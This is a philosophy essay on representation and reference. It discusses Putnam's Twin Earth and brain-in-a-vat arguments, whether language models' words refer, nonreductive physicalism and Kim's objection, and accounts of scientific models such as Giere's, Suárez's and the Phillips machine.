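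Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, attacked the traditional theory of meaning for assuming both that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state and that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. He developed the attack in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), where he imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could share every belief and image they associated with "water", but the word referred to H₂O for one and XYZ for the other. If the speaker from Earth had travelled to Twin Earth and called the liquid in its rivers "water", he would have been wrong.

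The example supports Van Gulick's claim that context matters, since the two users differ only in their surroundings. It gives less support to his claim about access. On Twin Earth, the traveller can drink XYZ, wash in it and predict where it will flow as well as the locals can, so his access to it is as good as theirs. Yet on Putnam's view his word does not refer to it. The traveller and the locals differ in the history of the word on their planets.

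What a word refers to can also depend on other people in the speaker's community. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that "elm" still meant elms when he said it, because he relied on people who could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

*Reason, Truth and History* applies these ideas to scepticism. Putnam imagines that every thinking creature has always been a brain in a vat, and that a computer gives them a shared illusion of an ordinary world. The machinery exists by cosmic accident, so no outside scientist can connect the brains' words to real vats. The brains use the word "vat", but no vat has ever affected their use of it in the way that trees affect people's use of "tree". Their word refers at most to vats in the illusion, or to the parts of the program that produce them.

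Putnam then argues that our sentence "we are brains in a vat" is false whether or not we are such brains. If we are, the sentence means that we are brains in a vat within the illusion, which is false because within the illusion we have bodies and walk around. If we are not, the sentence is false in the ordinary way.

The argument works only for brains that have always been in a vat. If someone had removed a person's brain last night, its words would still have their old connections. Lewis accepts that a brain that says "I am in Vienna" need not be mistaken, since its word "Vienna" does not refer to the real city. But he objects that the brain could avoid a few such errors and still be radically deceived about much else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, it is still far from clear what Putnam's argument proves.

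Other critics say that if Putnam were right, people could not know what their own words mean without first finding out what caused them to use those words. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that the causal theory does not have this consequence, but criticises how Putnam defends the theory.

### The machine that talks about apples

Between his examples of the ant and the brain in a vat, Putnam discusses a machine that can converse in English well enough to pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person. The machine has no eyes, ears or limbs. It can talk at length about apples but could not recognise one placed in front of it.

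Putnam denies that the machine's words refer to apples, because it has no rules connecting words with anything but words. People have what he calls language entry rules, which take them from experience to speech, as when someone sees an apple and says "there's an apple". They also have language exit rules, which take them from words to action, as when someone says "I'm going to buy some apples" and goes to the shop. Without such rules, he says, the machine's conversation is only a play of syntax. It resembles intelligent talk in the way the ant's line resembles Churchill.

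Putnam recognizes that the comparison with the ant is imperfect. The ant would have left the same line if Churchill had never lived, but the programmers would presumably not have written the same program if there had never been any apples. The machine is therefore causally connected to apples through its programmers. Putnam considers this connection too weak for reference, mainly because the machine would go on producing the same sentences if every apple disappeared.

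If that last point applied to words one at a time, it would rule out real cases of reference. People still refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who died in 1932, although nobody's use of his name is now sensitive to whether he continues to exist. Putnam's argument is more plausible as a claim about the whole system. People who talk about Peano can connect many of their other words with things they see and do, but the machine cannot do this for any word.

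On this reading, the argument's first premise is that a system's words refer only if the system itself has entry and exit rules for at least some of them, and its second is that a system that merely exchanges text has no such rules. Recent defenders of language models mostly reject the first premise. Engineers who connect models to cameras and robot arms are instead building systems that do more than exchange text.

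### Whether language models' words refer

Large language models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in enormous collections of text. A model that has learned only from text resembles Putnam's machine, except that nobody wrote its rules by hand.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use Putnam's earlier work to answer this kind of worry. They compare ants whose trail happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a student who texts the same sentence. Luke has read one sentence about Peano, and it was false, because Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved incompleteness. Everything substantive Luke believes about Peano fits Gödel better. His text still makes a false claim about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

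They argue that if one sentence is enough for Luke to refer to Peano, a model that learns from the same sentence is not prevented from referring to him merely because it has no experience of him. The text's history already connects it to Peano, even if the model has no access to that history. They take the central question to be whether a language model belongs to the speech community. They do not claim to settle this, but they think a model's ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence that it does.

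Mandelkern and Linzen also consider whether speakers must intend to refer. Luke can refer to Peano without an accurate idea of him, but he may need an implicit intention to use the name as others do, which we can attribute even to a child. They leave open whether a language model can have even such an implicit intention.

The example of Luke shows less about language models than it may seem to. Luke lacks a connection with Peano in particular, but he can see, point, fetch and buy. Similarly, someone who cannot recognise elms relies on experts who can, and can ask one to look at a tree. Neither example covers a speaker with no entry or exit rules for any word.

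Mandelkern and Linzen's final thought experiment comes closer. Izzy has lived his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and communicates only through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write apparently competent English, including "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to accept that Izzy's words refer. This is a good counterexample to Putnam's requirement, since Izzy perceives nothing but text. But it may persuade us partly because of what we assume about Izzy. He has a living brain and presumably wants to leave, and if his message brings someone to open the door, his words have affected something other than text. It is less clear that people would accept that a system's words refer if they had no reason to think it wanted anything.

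Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers. The words in a printed encyclopedia refer to Peano, though the book does not refer to anything as a speaker does. A model's output might likewise refer because of the people who wrote the text it learned from. The output would then be very different from the ants' trail, but its content could still be derived from those writers. Their argument is therefore stronger as a reply to the comparison with ants than as evidence that a model's own states have content.

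### Vectors, selection and training

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) does discuss internal states. It starts from a problem the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to more unfamiliar symbols, and nothing connects the symbols to the world. Harnad thought symbolic AI programs were in this position. Language models instead compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem arises for vectors.

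Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that researchers call grounding, such as links between a representation and sensory states, or links among words. Only one of them, referential grounding, connects a representation with what it is about in the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post with the same title as their paper, gives two conditions for it. The representation must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have preserved the representation because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

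They argue that language models can meet both conditions. People write about a world that they perceive and act in, so their text carries information about that world. Developers then train chatbots further to give accurate answers. If this training preserves an internal state because the state helps the model give true answers about apples, the state's success depends on what apples are like. More tentatively, they suggest that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough, for example when a model must track the pieces in a board game to predict legal moves.

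Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore reject both Putnam's requirement of entry and exit rules and his claim that a causal chain through other people is too weak. They point out that people also rely on testimony, books and instruments to learn about quarks and ancient cities. They accept that language models differ substantially from people in depending completely on such chains.

It is still unclear what the training selects for. If human raters reward answers they believe to be true, an answer that repeats a common mistake about apples would earn a reward, and a correct answer that surprised the raters might not. The states that survive could carry information about apples or about raters' opinions of apples, and the training does not distinguish the two where they agree. This is a version of the disjunction problem. Children who learn from their parents face it too, but they can eventually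 check what they were told by looking at an apple.

In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak raises a different objection: the internal states of a simple industrial controller also guide successful behaviour, because engineers tune it until it works, so how does a language model differ? Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller's states represent something very simple, such as a temperature. They do not claim that having content makes a system understand language or gives it a mind. Anyone who thinks a thermostat plainly represents nothing will want a further condition on representation.

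Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the only kind relevant to language models, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. More fluent conversation would not solve it. Putnam stipulates that his machine converses as well as a person, and people who agree about everything it can say may still disagree about whether its words refer.

### Images, tools and robot bodies

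A model that also learned from pictures of apples would still need something to connect its representations with apples. Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, discusses a proposal by the philosopher Anders Søgaard to match a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for objects. Some experiments suggest that the two sets of vectors can have the same geometrical structure. Matching them would connect the word "apple" with a particular region of the vision model's vectors, which is more than a dictionary does. But those vectors are also representations, and similarity of structure cannot connect them with apples, for the reason the permutation argument gives.

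Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training gave its states a further function. If engineers attach a language model to a robot just to translate spoken commands into movements, those movements do not give the model's words new referents.

Putnam's rules suggest a different conclusion about that robot. The robot as a whole can go from a camera image to "there's an apple", and from "fetch the apple" to fetching it, so it has entry and exit rules even if the language model inside it has neither. Whether the words refer then depends on whether the user is the robot or the model, a question that Van Gulick's relation makes explicit.

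The two views agree better about vision-language-action models, which control robots directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. These systems learn jointly from images, language, records of movement and information about the robot's joints. They satisfy Putnam's rules, and a robot controlled by one would fail to fetch an apple if every apple disappeared. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot change its surroundings as intended, so the systems also seem to have the right history of selection.

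Language models that use search engines and other software are harder to classify. Such a system can look up this year's apple harvest, so it is no longer insensitive to whether apples still exist, but what it finds is usually more text. If it orders apples from a shop, it has an exit rule of a sort, although people or other machines fulfil the order. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, a planning component or the whole system as it operates over time. They also suggest that the contents of a system with such an unusual history may not correspond to any human concepts.

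### What Putnam withdrew in 1999

Putnam revised much of the philosophy surrounding these arguments in *The Threefold Cord* (1999). In *Reason, Truth and History*, he had treated truth as what people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. He gave up that account, along with the attempt to explain understanding in terms of verification, and accepted that some claims may be true even if nobody could ever verify them.

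Putnam also gave up a view of perception that he thought had misled him. In his earlier work, he had treated experiences as inner effects of the world that lay between the mind and outside things. If people had access only to these effects, it would be hard to see how their words could refer to anything else, and any explanation might look like just more theory. He now defended what he called natural realism, the view that in ordinary perception people are aware of cats and apples themselves, not of images that stand for them.

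On this view, nobody has to explain from scratch how the word "cat" comes to be about cats, because people who see and handle cats are already in contact with them. Critics may reply that this assumes the relation that needed explaining. Putnam still denied that representations refer by their own nature, and still held that meaning depends on a speaker's surroundings. But he no longer thought an argument about reference required him to define truth in terms of what people could verify.

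## Why Van Gulick and Putnam deny that psychology reduces to physics

Putnam and Van Gulick both used the pragmatic view of representation to defend the position that people are wholly physical, but that physics cannot take over psychology's role in explaining behaviour. Van Gulick calls this position nonreductive physicalism, and in 2001 he described it as more or less the majority view among philosophers of mind. Putnam, in *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), thinks that people who ask whether we consist of matter or "soul-stuff" are really afraid that someone will show that electricity, magnetism and quantum chemistry are the true explanation of our behaviour. He argues that this cannot happen, whatever we consist of.

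### Reducing things and reducing descriptions

The claim that the mind reduces to the brain may be about things or about descriptions. Van Gulick calls the reduction of things ontological. It relates objects, properties or events, as when scientists discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge. He calls the reduction of descriptions representational. It relates theories, concepts or models, as when physicists derive the laws of heat from the mechanics of molecules.

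Nonreductive physicalists accept an ontological reduction but reject most representational ones. They usually say that physical states realize mental states. For example, engineers can build an amplifier from many different components, but in each case the components and their arrangement determine that the device amplifies. The claim about realization is stronger than the claim that minds have only physical parts, because a thing with only physical parts might still have non-physical properties.

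The traditional standard for reducing one description to another is derivation, in which the laws of one theory follow from the laws of the other, together with bridge principles that connect the two vocabularies. Some philosophers, such as David Chalmers, also require these connections to be knowable by reasoning alone. Van Gulick thinks physicalists can reject both standards, and he proposes one based on use.

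### Van Gulick's test

Van Gulick's test applies his four-term relation, in which a user U uses a description R in a context C to represent X. Given an R from one theory, he asks whether the other theory supplies a description R* that U can use similarly in C, or at least some description that U can use to represent X in another context. Reduction then requires the new description to give U the same access as R.

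Temperature passes this test fairly easily. The average kinetic energy of a gas molecule moving from place to place is 3/2 × k × T, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. This is about 9.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 180°C and 9.8 × 10⁻²¹ at 200°C. An oven dial could show these figures, and a cook who got used to them could bake as well as before.

Van Gulick expects reduction to fail for first-person concepts, which people apply to their own mental states from the inside. He says these concepts are embedded in the processes by which people monitor and regulate their own minds. When a woman in an argument notices that she is getting angry, she may already be lowering her voice, and the noticing is part of how she controls her anger. A neuroscientist watching her brain on a scanner might predict that she will shout, but his description plays no part in her self-control.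 Van Gulick concludes that these differences in context alone seem enough to make equivalence between first-person and physical concepts impossible for all practical purposes.

Van Gulick's argument differs from a better-known one by Thomas Nagel and Frank Jackson. They held that some facts, such as what it is like to taste a pineapple, can be fully understood only by someone who has had the experience, though Jackson later changed his mind. If they were right, there would be a limit on what physics can express. Van Gulick's argument would still apply if there were no such facts.

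A reductionist could reply that the woman can do what the cook did. If anger were always the same type of brain state, N, she could learn to think "I'm in N" instead of "I'm angry", and the new thought would help her calm down just as well. Van Gulick might say that this is her old concept with a new name. But the oven dial is also an old instrument with new numbers, and it still seems to be a fair case of reduction, because a formula connects temperature with molecular energy. Nobody has such a formula for anger. So whether first-person concepts fail the test may depend less on their context than on whether each kind of mental state corresponds to a single kind of physical state.

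### The peg and the board

Putnam's best-known example against reduction involves a peg and a board rather than minds. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) describes a board with a round hole 1 inch in diameter and a square hole with 1-inch sides. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one.

The peg is 1/16 of an inch narrower than the square hole, but each face measures 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, from corner to corner, so its corners catch on the rim of the round hole. The explanation also depends on the peg and board being rigid, since a soft rubber peg might squeeze through.

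Suppose someone instead lists the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board. In principle, one could deduce from the list and the laws of physics which hole the peg goes through. According to Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism*, Putnam argued in 1973 that this deduction would not be an explanation, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features of a situation and not bury them in irrelevant information. The list does not single out the fact that the peg is too wide at the corners. It is also useless for a steel peg of the same size, which would not go through the round hole for the same reason.

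Sober objects that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. The peg's colour is irrelevant to whether it fits, but its particles matter because they give it its size and rigidity. Sober argues that they matter even if other particles would have made no difference as long as the peg's dimensions stayed the same. A fair comparison would also have to change the dimensions while keeping all the particles as they are, which is impossible.

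Sober adds that people sometimes need fine detail. Suppose that every cigarette contains one of two carcinogens, and that half of smokers inhale each. If one carcinogen gives a 20% risk of lung cancer and the other 10%, the risk for smokers in general is 15%, which is wrong for both groups. He concludes that the choice between a general explanation and a detailed one is a matter of taste.

Lugg objects more directly that reduction requires only that the higher-level laws be derivable, so a derivation that explains nothing to anyone would still be enough. Putnam also argued that the laws of a higher-level science follow from physics only with the help of assumptions that are accidental from the point of view of physics, such as the conditions that make an economy capitalist. Lugg replies that the same is true within physics. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow approximately from Newton's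 only if the central body is much heavier than the others and all of them are far apart, yet people regard Kepler's laws as reducible to Newton's. Lugg is right if reduction means derivation, but his objection does not affect Van Gulick's test, because a derivation too long for anyone to use would fail it.

### Garfinkel on contrastive questions

Alan Garfinkel, whose *Forms of Explanation* (1981) Van Gulick cites in support, held that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. He illustrates this with an anecdote in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places. *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, calls the story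 apocryphal. It analyses a why-question into a fact, its foils (the alternatives to it) and a standard of relevance for answers.

This makes Putnam's argument more precise. If someone asks why the peg went through the square hole and not the round one, the answer is its shape and size. If they ask why it went through smoothly instead of sticking halfway, the answer may be a patch of rough wood that the sides of the hole happened not to touch, and a much finer description of the surfaces would help. Sober is right that neither level is better for every purpose. But once someone has chosen a question, their taste doesn't determine which facts answer it.

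The same applies to actions. Suppose Jerry feeds the cat but not the dog because he believes that only the cat is hungry. A full account of his neurons and muscles would cover the movements he actually made. But the belief also explains why he would have fed the cat even if he had used his other hand.

### Kim's objection

Jaegwon Kim argued in a 1989 paper, "The Myth of Nonreductive Materialism", that the position is unstable. On his view, its supporters have to accept reduction or give up something that they want to keep. The encyclopedia entry *Nonreductive Physicalism* presents an argument about causes that he made in 1987 and again in 1998, also using the example of a man called Jerry who feeds a cat:

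1. Jerry's beliefs and desires cause him to feed the cat.
2. Physical events make up those beliefs and desires, and further physical events make up the feeding.
3. The earlier physical events are sufficient to cause the later ones, and so to cause the feeding.
4. It is implausible that the feeding has two separate sufficient causes, or that the mental and physical causes are each only part of what was needed.
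5. So Jerry's beliefs and desires cause the feeding only if they are the same as the physical causes.

If they are the same, Kim thinks, psychology reduces after all. If they are not, Jerry's beliefs and desires cause nothing. A physicalist cannot instead hold that mental states have powers of their own that physical laws do not determine, because such powers could change what particles do in ways that break those laws.

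A common reply is to reject the fourth step. According to the entry, Derk Pereboom and others argue that Jerry's belief consists of physical events without being identical to them, since he could have had the same belief even if a few of his neural pathways had been different. A cause and the parts that make it up can both produce an effect without producing it twice, as when a brick wall and its bricks both stop a ball.

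Van Gulick suggests another reply, that a larger pattern selects which of its parts' causal powers have an effect. For example, in most materials the magnetic fields of the molecules point in random directions and cancel out. In a magnet they line up, so the arrangement makes a large difference without breaking any law about molecules. He admits it is debatable whether this gives the pattern enough causal power of its own.

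The comparison with the wall makes Kim's fourth step doubtful, though Kim can still ask what power the belief has that its parts do not. The pragmatic account of representation doesn't help answer him, because his objection is about causation and would remain even if physical and mental descriptions were useful for entirely different purposes.

### Whether the limits of users show anything about the world

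Van Gulick reports Putnam's view that it hardly matters to us what an all-knowing God could understand through physics, because our theories are tools for agents with limited minds in particular situations. A being that could track every particle at once might not need psychology. Critics can reply that the failure of reduction then shows something about us, not about the mind. *Nonreductive Physicalism* cites Jaworski (2002) for a similar complaint, that when people find a law too long and complicated to be satisfying, the failing may be only theirs.

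Van Gulick grants this and uses it against dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lacks conscious experience, and infers that consciousness is something beyond the physical. Van Gulick answers that what we can conceive may depend on the limits of our concepts. Likewise, even if we cannot derive psychology from physics, mental states may still be physical. He therefore still holds that all things are physical, and does not regard the missing derivation as a failure.

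He doesn't claim that this settles the matter. Physicalists help decide what counts as solving their problem, but astrologers do the same for theirs, and outsiders need not accept either group's judgment. He also admits that saying the brain realizes consciousness will "ring a little hollow" until someone has a concrete model of how it does so.

Putnam would find it harder to grant the critics' point, because he wanted to show that nobody could expose our behaviour as mechanical. If physics fails to explain our behaviour only because the descriptions are too long for us, a more capable being might succeed. Putnam's better answer is that the wooden and steel pegs fail to fit for the same reason, which is their shape. Even a being that could follow every particle would miss this unless it also noticed the shape, so his answer does not depend on anyone's limits.

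### Whether the argument needs four terms

In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on users. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. He accepts that every exchange of money is a physical event, but some exchanges involve strings of shell beads, others dollar bills and others a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unrelated alternatives, and Fodor thinks it very unlikely that any law of physics would use such a list. He expects the same of psychology, since different nervous systems, and perhaps machines, may reach the same psychological result in different ways.

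Kim replied that this would undermine psychological laws. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so he argued that what is true of some samples of jade is a poor guide to the rest. Mental kinds as mixed as jade would not support laws either. Ned Block answered that all samples of jade share an appearance, so some generalizations about them hold. Similarly, different nervous systems may have enough in common to support psychological laws, but whether they do is a question for research.

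Putnam's peg example relies only on the claim that a good explanation depends on what someone is asking. A defender of the two-term picture can accept this and say that the list of particles represents the peg correctly and in full but is still a poor answer to the question about the holes.

She can also accept much of what Van Gulick says about first-person concepts. Even if "anger" and "N" stand for the same state, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus, only one of them may help a person control their temper. On her view, the terms differ in use, not in what they represent. Van Gulick needs the four-term relation, on the reading where access makes content, only if he wants to say that physics fails to represent something when it fails to give us the same access. He does not need it to show that psychology is indispensable in practice.

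## Scientific models and the people who use them

Several philosophers of science hold that a model represents something only because people use it to represent that thing. They arrived at relations much like Van Gulick's by looking at how scientists work, mostly without a theory of the mind.

### Giere's formula

In *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, Giere (2004) proposes starting from the activity of representing, which he describes as "S uses X to represent W for purposes P". S is a scientist or group of scientists, X is the vehicle, and W is an aspect of the world.

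One of his examples is the simple harmonic oscillator, a model in which a force pulls a mass back towards its resting point in proportion to its distance from that point. A full swing takes 2π√(m/k) seconds, where m is the mass and k the strength of the pull. The same equation fits a weight on a spring, a pendulum with a small swing, the end of a beam or a molecule of two atoms, so a physicist has to specify what it represents, such as a particular weight on a particular spring. If the weight is half a kilogram and k is 20 newtons per metre, the model gives 0.99 seconds. If her stopwatch shows 1.02, the model is about 3% out, and whether that is accurate enough depends on what she is using the model for.

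Giere thinks scientists often represent things by exploiting similarities, but, like Goodman, he denies that similarity is what makes a model represent something. The scientist chooses which similarities count. When James Watson built a model of DNA from tin and cardboard, he claimed that DNA had the model's shape, not that it contained tin. Toon (2012) thinks bringing in scientists is a promising way to defend similarity, but argues that Giere's account fails to capture what they do when they use a model. Giere (2010) later made the user's intention explicit, writing in *An agent-based conception of models and scientific representation* that agents intend to use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose.

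Bas van Fraassen makes the more general claim in his book *Scientific Representation* (2008) that nothing represents anything unless someone uses, makes or takes it to do so. On this view, a tourist who takes the ant's line in the sand as a picture of Churchill would give it a content it did not have before, even though the ant did not draw anyone.

### Purposes in place of context

Giere's and Van Gulick's accounts of representation both include a vehicle, a target and a user. Giere's fourth term is the user's purposes, while Van Gulick's is the context of use, which includes surroundings the user may not know about. If the weather changes and a pilot forgets to reset her altimeter, her purpose stays the same. Giere could say that the change affects how well the altimeter fits the world, not what it represents. This seems right, since the altimeter still represents height but is now wrong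 about it.

Giere illustrates the role of purposes with water. Scientists model water as a collection of molecules when they study diffusion, and as a continuous fluid when they study flow through pipes. Their purpose determines which model they choose, but both models are about water. Watson's model better shows how purpose can affect a model's content, because his aim of finding DNA's structure determined which of the model's features represented anything about DNA.

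The two relations also differ in who can be a user. Giere's users have intentions, which rules out Van Gulick's rat, since a rat presumably has no intentions about its hippocampus.

### Suárez on inference

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez sets two conditions that a model must meet to represent a target. The model must have "representational force", the capacity to lead a competent and informed user to consider the target. It must also allow such users to draw specific inferences about the target that they could not draw equally well from an arbitrary sign. Force depends on how people intend to use the model, so a spiral staircase can represent a spring for one purpose and DNA for another.

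To illustrate inference, Suárez imagines two pens on a sheet of paper, where the pens represent ships and the paper represents the sea. By moving the pens, a user can work out that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. The user could not learn this if the paper represented the ships and the pens represented the sea.

An inference can be correct in Suárez's sense even if its conclusion is false. A photograph of him waving a Union Jack at a royal parade might lead a well-informed viewer to infer, wrongly, that he is British. His account therefore allows for misrepresentation. A model also doesn't stop representing just because someone cannot use it, since the fault may lie with the user. Suárez deliberately offers only necessary conditions for representation, because he thinks scientists represent things in too many ways for any general account to give sufficient ones.

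### The Phillips machine

In 1949 the New Zealand economist Bill Phillips built a machine that models a national economy with water flowing through tanks and pipes. To use it, an economist needs a key, which is a rule for translating facts about the water into claims about money. Suppose the key and settings are as follows, with invented figures.

| In the machine | In the economy |
|---|---|
| 1 litre of water | £1 billion |
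| 1 minute | 1 year |
| Main flow of 10 litres a minute | National income of £10 billion a year |
| 40% of the main flow drains away | People put 40% of income into saving, taxes and imports |
| 4 litres a minute flow in | Investment, government spending and exports add £4 billion a year |

The main flow is steady because 4 litres a minute drain away and 4 flow in. The economist now opens the government spending valve to add another 0.2 litres a minute. Sixty per cent of this extra water comes round again and adds 0.12, then 60% of that adds 0.072, and so on. The total increase is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so the main flow settles at 10.5 litres a minute. Using the key, she infers that spending another £200 million a year would raise national income by £500 million a year. She may be wrong, for example because people would save more of the extra income than the settings allow for. She also uses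 the key to decide what to ignore, so she doesn't infer from a leaking joint that money is disappearing from the economy.

If she halves the value of a litre, the same flow represents an income of £5 billion instead of £10 billion. The content changes while the vehicle and the target stay the same, as happens when the pilot resets the altimeter.

A plumber without the key could predict the flows as well as the economist. *Inference and Representation* (Hudson, 2024), a review of Suárez's book of the same name, explains that Suárez distinguishes "vertical" rules of inference, which concern the workings of the model itself, from "horizontal" ones, which lead from the model to its target. The plumber has only vertical rules, so he knows that opening one valve by 0.2 raises the main flow by 0.5 but cannot infer anything about income.

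On Suárez's account, the machine still represents the economy when the plumber looks at it, because competent people have an established use for it. Contessa (2007), in *Scientific Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, holds that a vehicle represents a target for a user if and only if the user interprets the vehicle in terms of the target, so the machine does not represent an economy for the plumber. A museum visitor who has read the label but not the key is a harder case. She knows what the machine is about, just as someone can recognise that a painting depicts something without knowing enough history to learn much from it. Suárez's separation of force from inference fits her case well, but Contessa would have to decide whether reading a label counts as interpreting the machine.

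Hudson reports an objection by James Nguyen and Roman Frigg, who say that Suárez does not explain what makes a model represent its target. People usually have some idea of what a model means before they work out what to infer from it, but Suárez's account reverses this order. The Phillips machine supports the objection, since the economist draws a conclusion about pounds only because she already takes the water to stand for money. Suárez would reply that this is true of the Phillips machine, but that no deeper explanation covers every model.

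### The salt shaker and Madagascar

In *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, Callender and Cohen (2006) draw on Grice to argue that models, words and signals all have derived content, which people give them by stipulation. They think the hard problem is how mental states represent, so philosophers should have been looking for an explanation in the philosophy of mind.

Callender and Cohen's best-known example is a salt shaker on a dinner table, which can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. A guest who is asked about her favourite land mass can then answer by drawing attention to the shaker. An upturned right hand is a better choice for representing the state of Michigan, because its similar shape helps people work out where places are, but Callender and Cohen insist that a left hand could represent Michigan too. On their view, similarity and inference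 affect how useful a vehicle is, not whether it represents. They would say, for example, that scientists avoid using live jellyfish as models only because jellyfish sting. Giere and Suárez would therefore have no real dispute, since each describes one feature that makes a vehicle convenient.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) objects that stipulating that a salt shaker represents Madagascar does not explain how anyone could learn about Madagascar from the shaker. If a pepper mill stands for Mozambique and the shaker is to its right, someone might infer that Madagascar is east of Mozambique, but this requires a further rule that matches positions on the table to positions on the globe.

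Without such a rule, the shaker has a target, Madagascar, but no content. It does not represent Madagascar as being any particular way, so it cannot be wrong. Callender and Cohen have a better example in the lanterns that Paul Revere's friend agreed to hang in a Boston church, one if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. One lantern would have been a false signal if the British had come by sea. Stipulation can therefore supply content as well as a target.

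Even so, Revere could learn from the lanterns only what his friend already believed. An economist can learn from the Phillips machine that £200 million of spending leads to a £500 million rise in income. Nobody stipulated that result, which follows from the key people stipulated and from how the plumbing works. Callender and Cohen seem right that the machine is about money because people decided it was. But they understate what usefulness contributes, because much of what the machine represents also depends on how it works.

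### Ruyant on maps and communities

*True Griceanism* (Ruyant 2021) sets out two criticisms of Callender and Cohen, one from Chuang Liu and one from Brandon Boesch. Liu distinguishes symbols, which only bring something to mind, from epistemic representations such as maps, which people can learn from. Boesch says that scientific communities "license" models, and *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (Boesch 2017) uses the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and their prey to argue that this licensing is part of what makes a model represent. Ruyant accepts much of both criticisms but thinks a more careful use of Grice's method can answer them.

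Like Grice, Ruyant invents a story to show how two concepts are related. A guide holds up a "turn left" or "turn right" sign at each junction. Later he writes a list of turns for each journey. A town with 20 places to visit would need 20 × 19 = 380 lists, many of them repeating the same turns, so he combines them in a single drawing with rules for reading off any route. The traveller can now choose a destination and find the way herself. Ruyant concludes that someone uses a vehicle as an epistemic representation when they can use rules to draw instructions or beliefs from it for a range of purposes, and they assume or pretend that the results are reliable. Stipulating that a salt shaker stands for the town would not be enough.

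Ruyant also distinguishes what a vehicle represents on one occasion from what it represents in general. Someone who tries to find his way around New York with a map of Mexico City is using it, unsuccessfully, to represent New York. It is still a map of Mexico City, and would be even if nobody used it, because under the community's norms its appropriate use is to represent Mexico City. The distinction also applies to Van Gulick's economist, whose model can misrepresent a foreign housing market on one occasion without any change in what it represents in general.

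Ruyant concedes to Callender and Cohen that what a model represents on a particular occasion depends on the user's mental states. The community's norms do not reduce to any one user's mental states, but they concern how people should use a vehicle, which involves making assumptions and inferences.

### The user's own thoughts

All these accounts rely on users whose thoughts already have content. In Giere's account scientists have purposes, in Suárez's they draw inferences, and the economist must be able to think about money before she can adopt the key. If those thoughts also needed a user to give them content, the regress of users would return.

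Pesonen (2026) tries to extend the inferential account to thoughts themselves in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, a draft from March 2026. Many psychologists hold that people plan and reason with mental models, flexible bodies of knowledge that let them work out what would happen if they took a given action. Pesonen argues that these models represent aspects of a situation because they help the agent draw useful inferences about it. He recognises that nobody can stipulate what their own mental models represent, since stipulating already requires a thought with content. He replaces stipulation with learning through goal-directed interaction with the environment.

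He illustrates this with research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Suppose an office worker gets a new task at the same desk. Her old habits no longer suit her goals, but if she overwrote them, she would have to relearn them when the old task came back. People seem to avoid this by storing a separate predictive model for each kind of situation. The brain selects a model that fits the available cues, checks its predictions against what happens, and replaces it if it keeps failing. The model's user is then, strictly, the "executive functions" within the worker, such as those that select actions, rather than the worker herself.

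This removes the need for stipulation but changes what counts as an error. Pesonen gives up truth and determinate reference in favour of adequacy for a purpose. By that measure, airliners' altimeters on the standard setting are adequate even when they misrepresent height. He also says the brain compares its predictions with its observations, not its models directly with the world. He therefore still has to explain why a prediction is about the task on the desk and not only about the next observation. The accounts of scientific models cannot help him, because they begin with people who can already think about desks, money and DNA.

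## Users inside the organism

Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, warn of the difficulties that arise when people carry assumptions about public signs over to states inside brains and AI systems. One natural assumption is that whatever uses a representation in the brain must understand it, as people understand the maps and models they use. Ryder describes the regress that results, in which the user's own thoughts need a further user to understand them, and so on without end.

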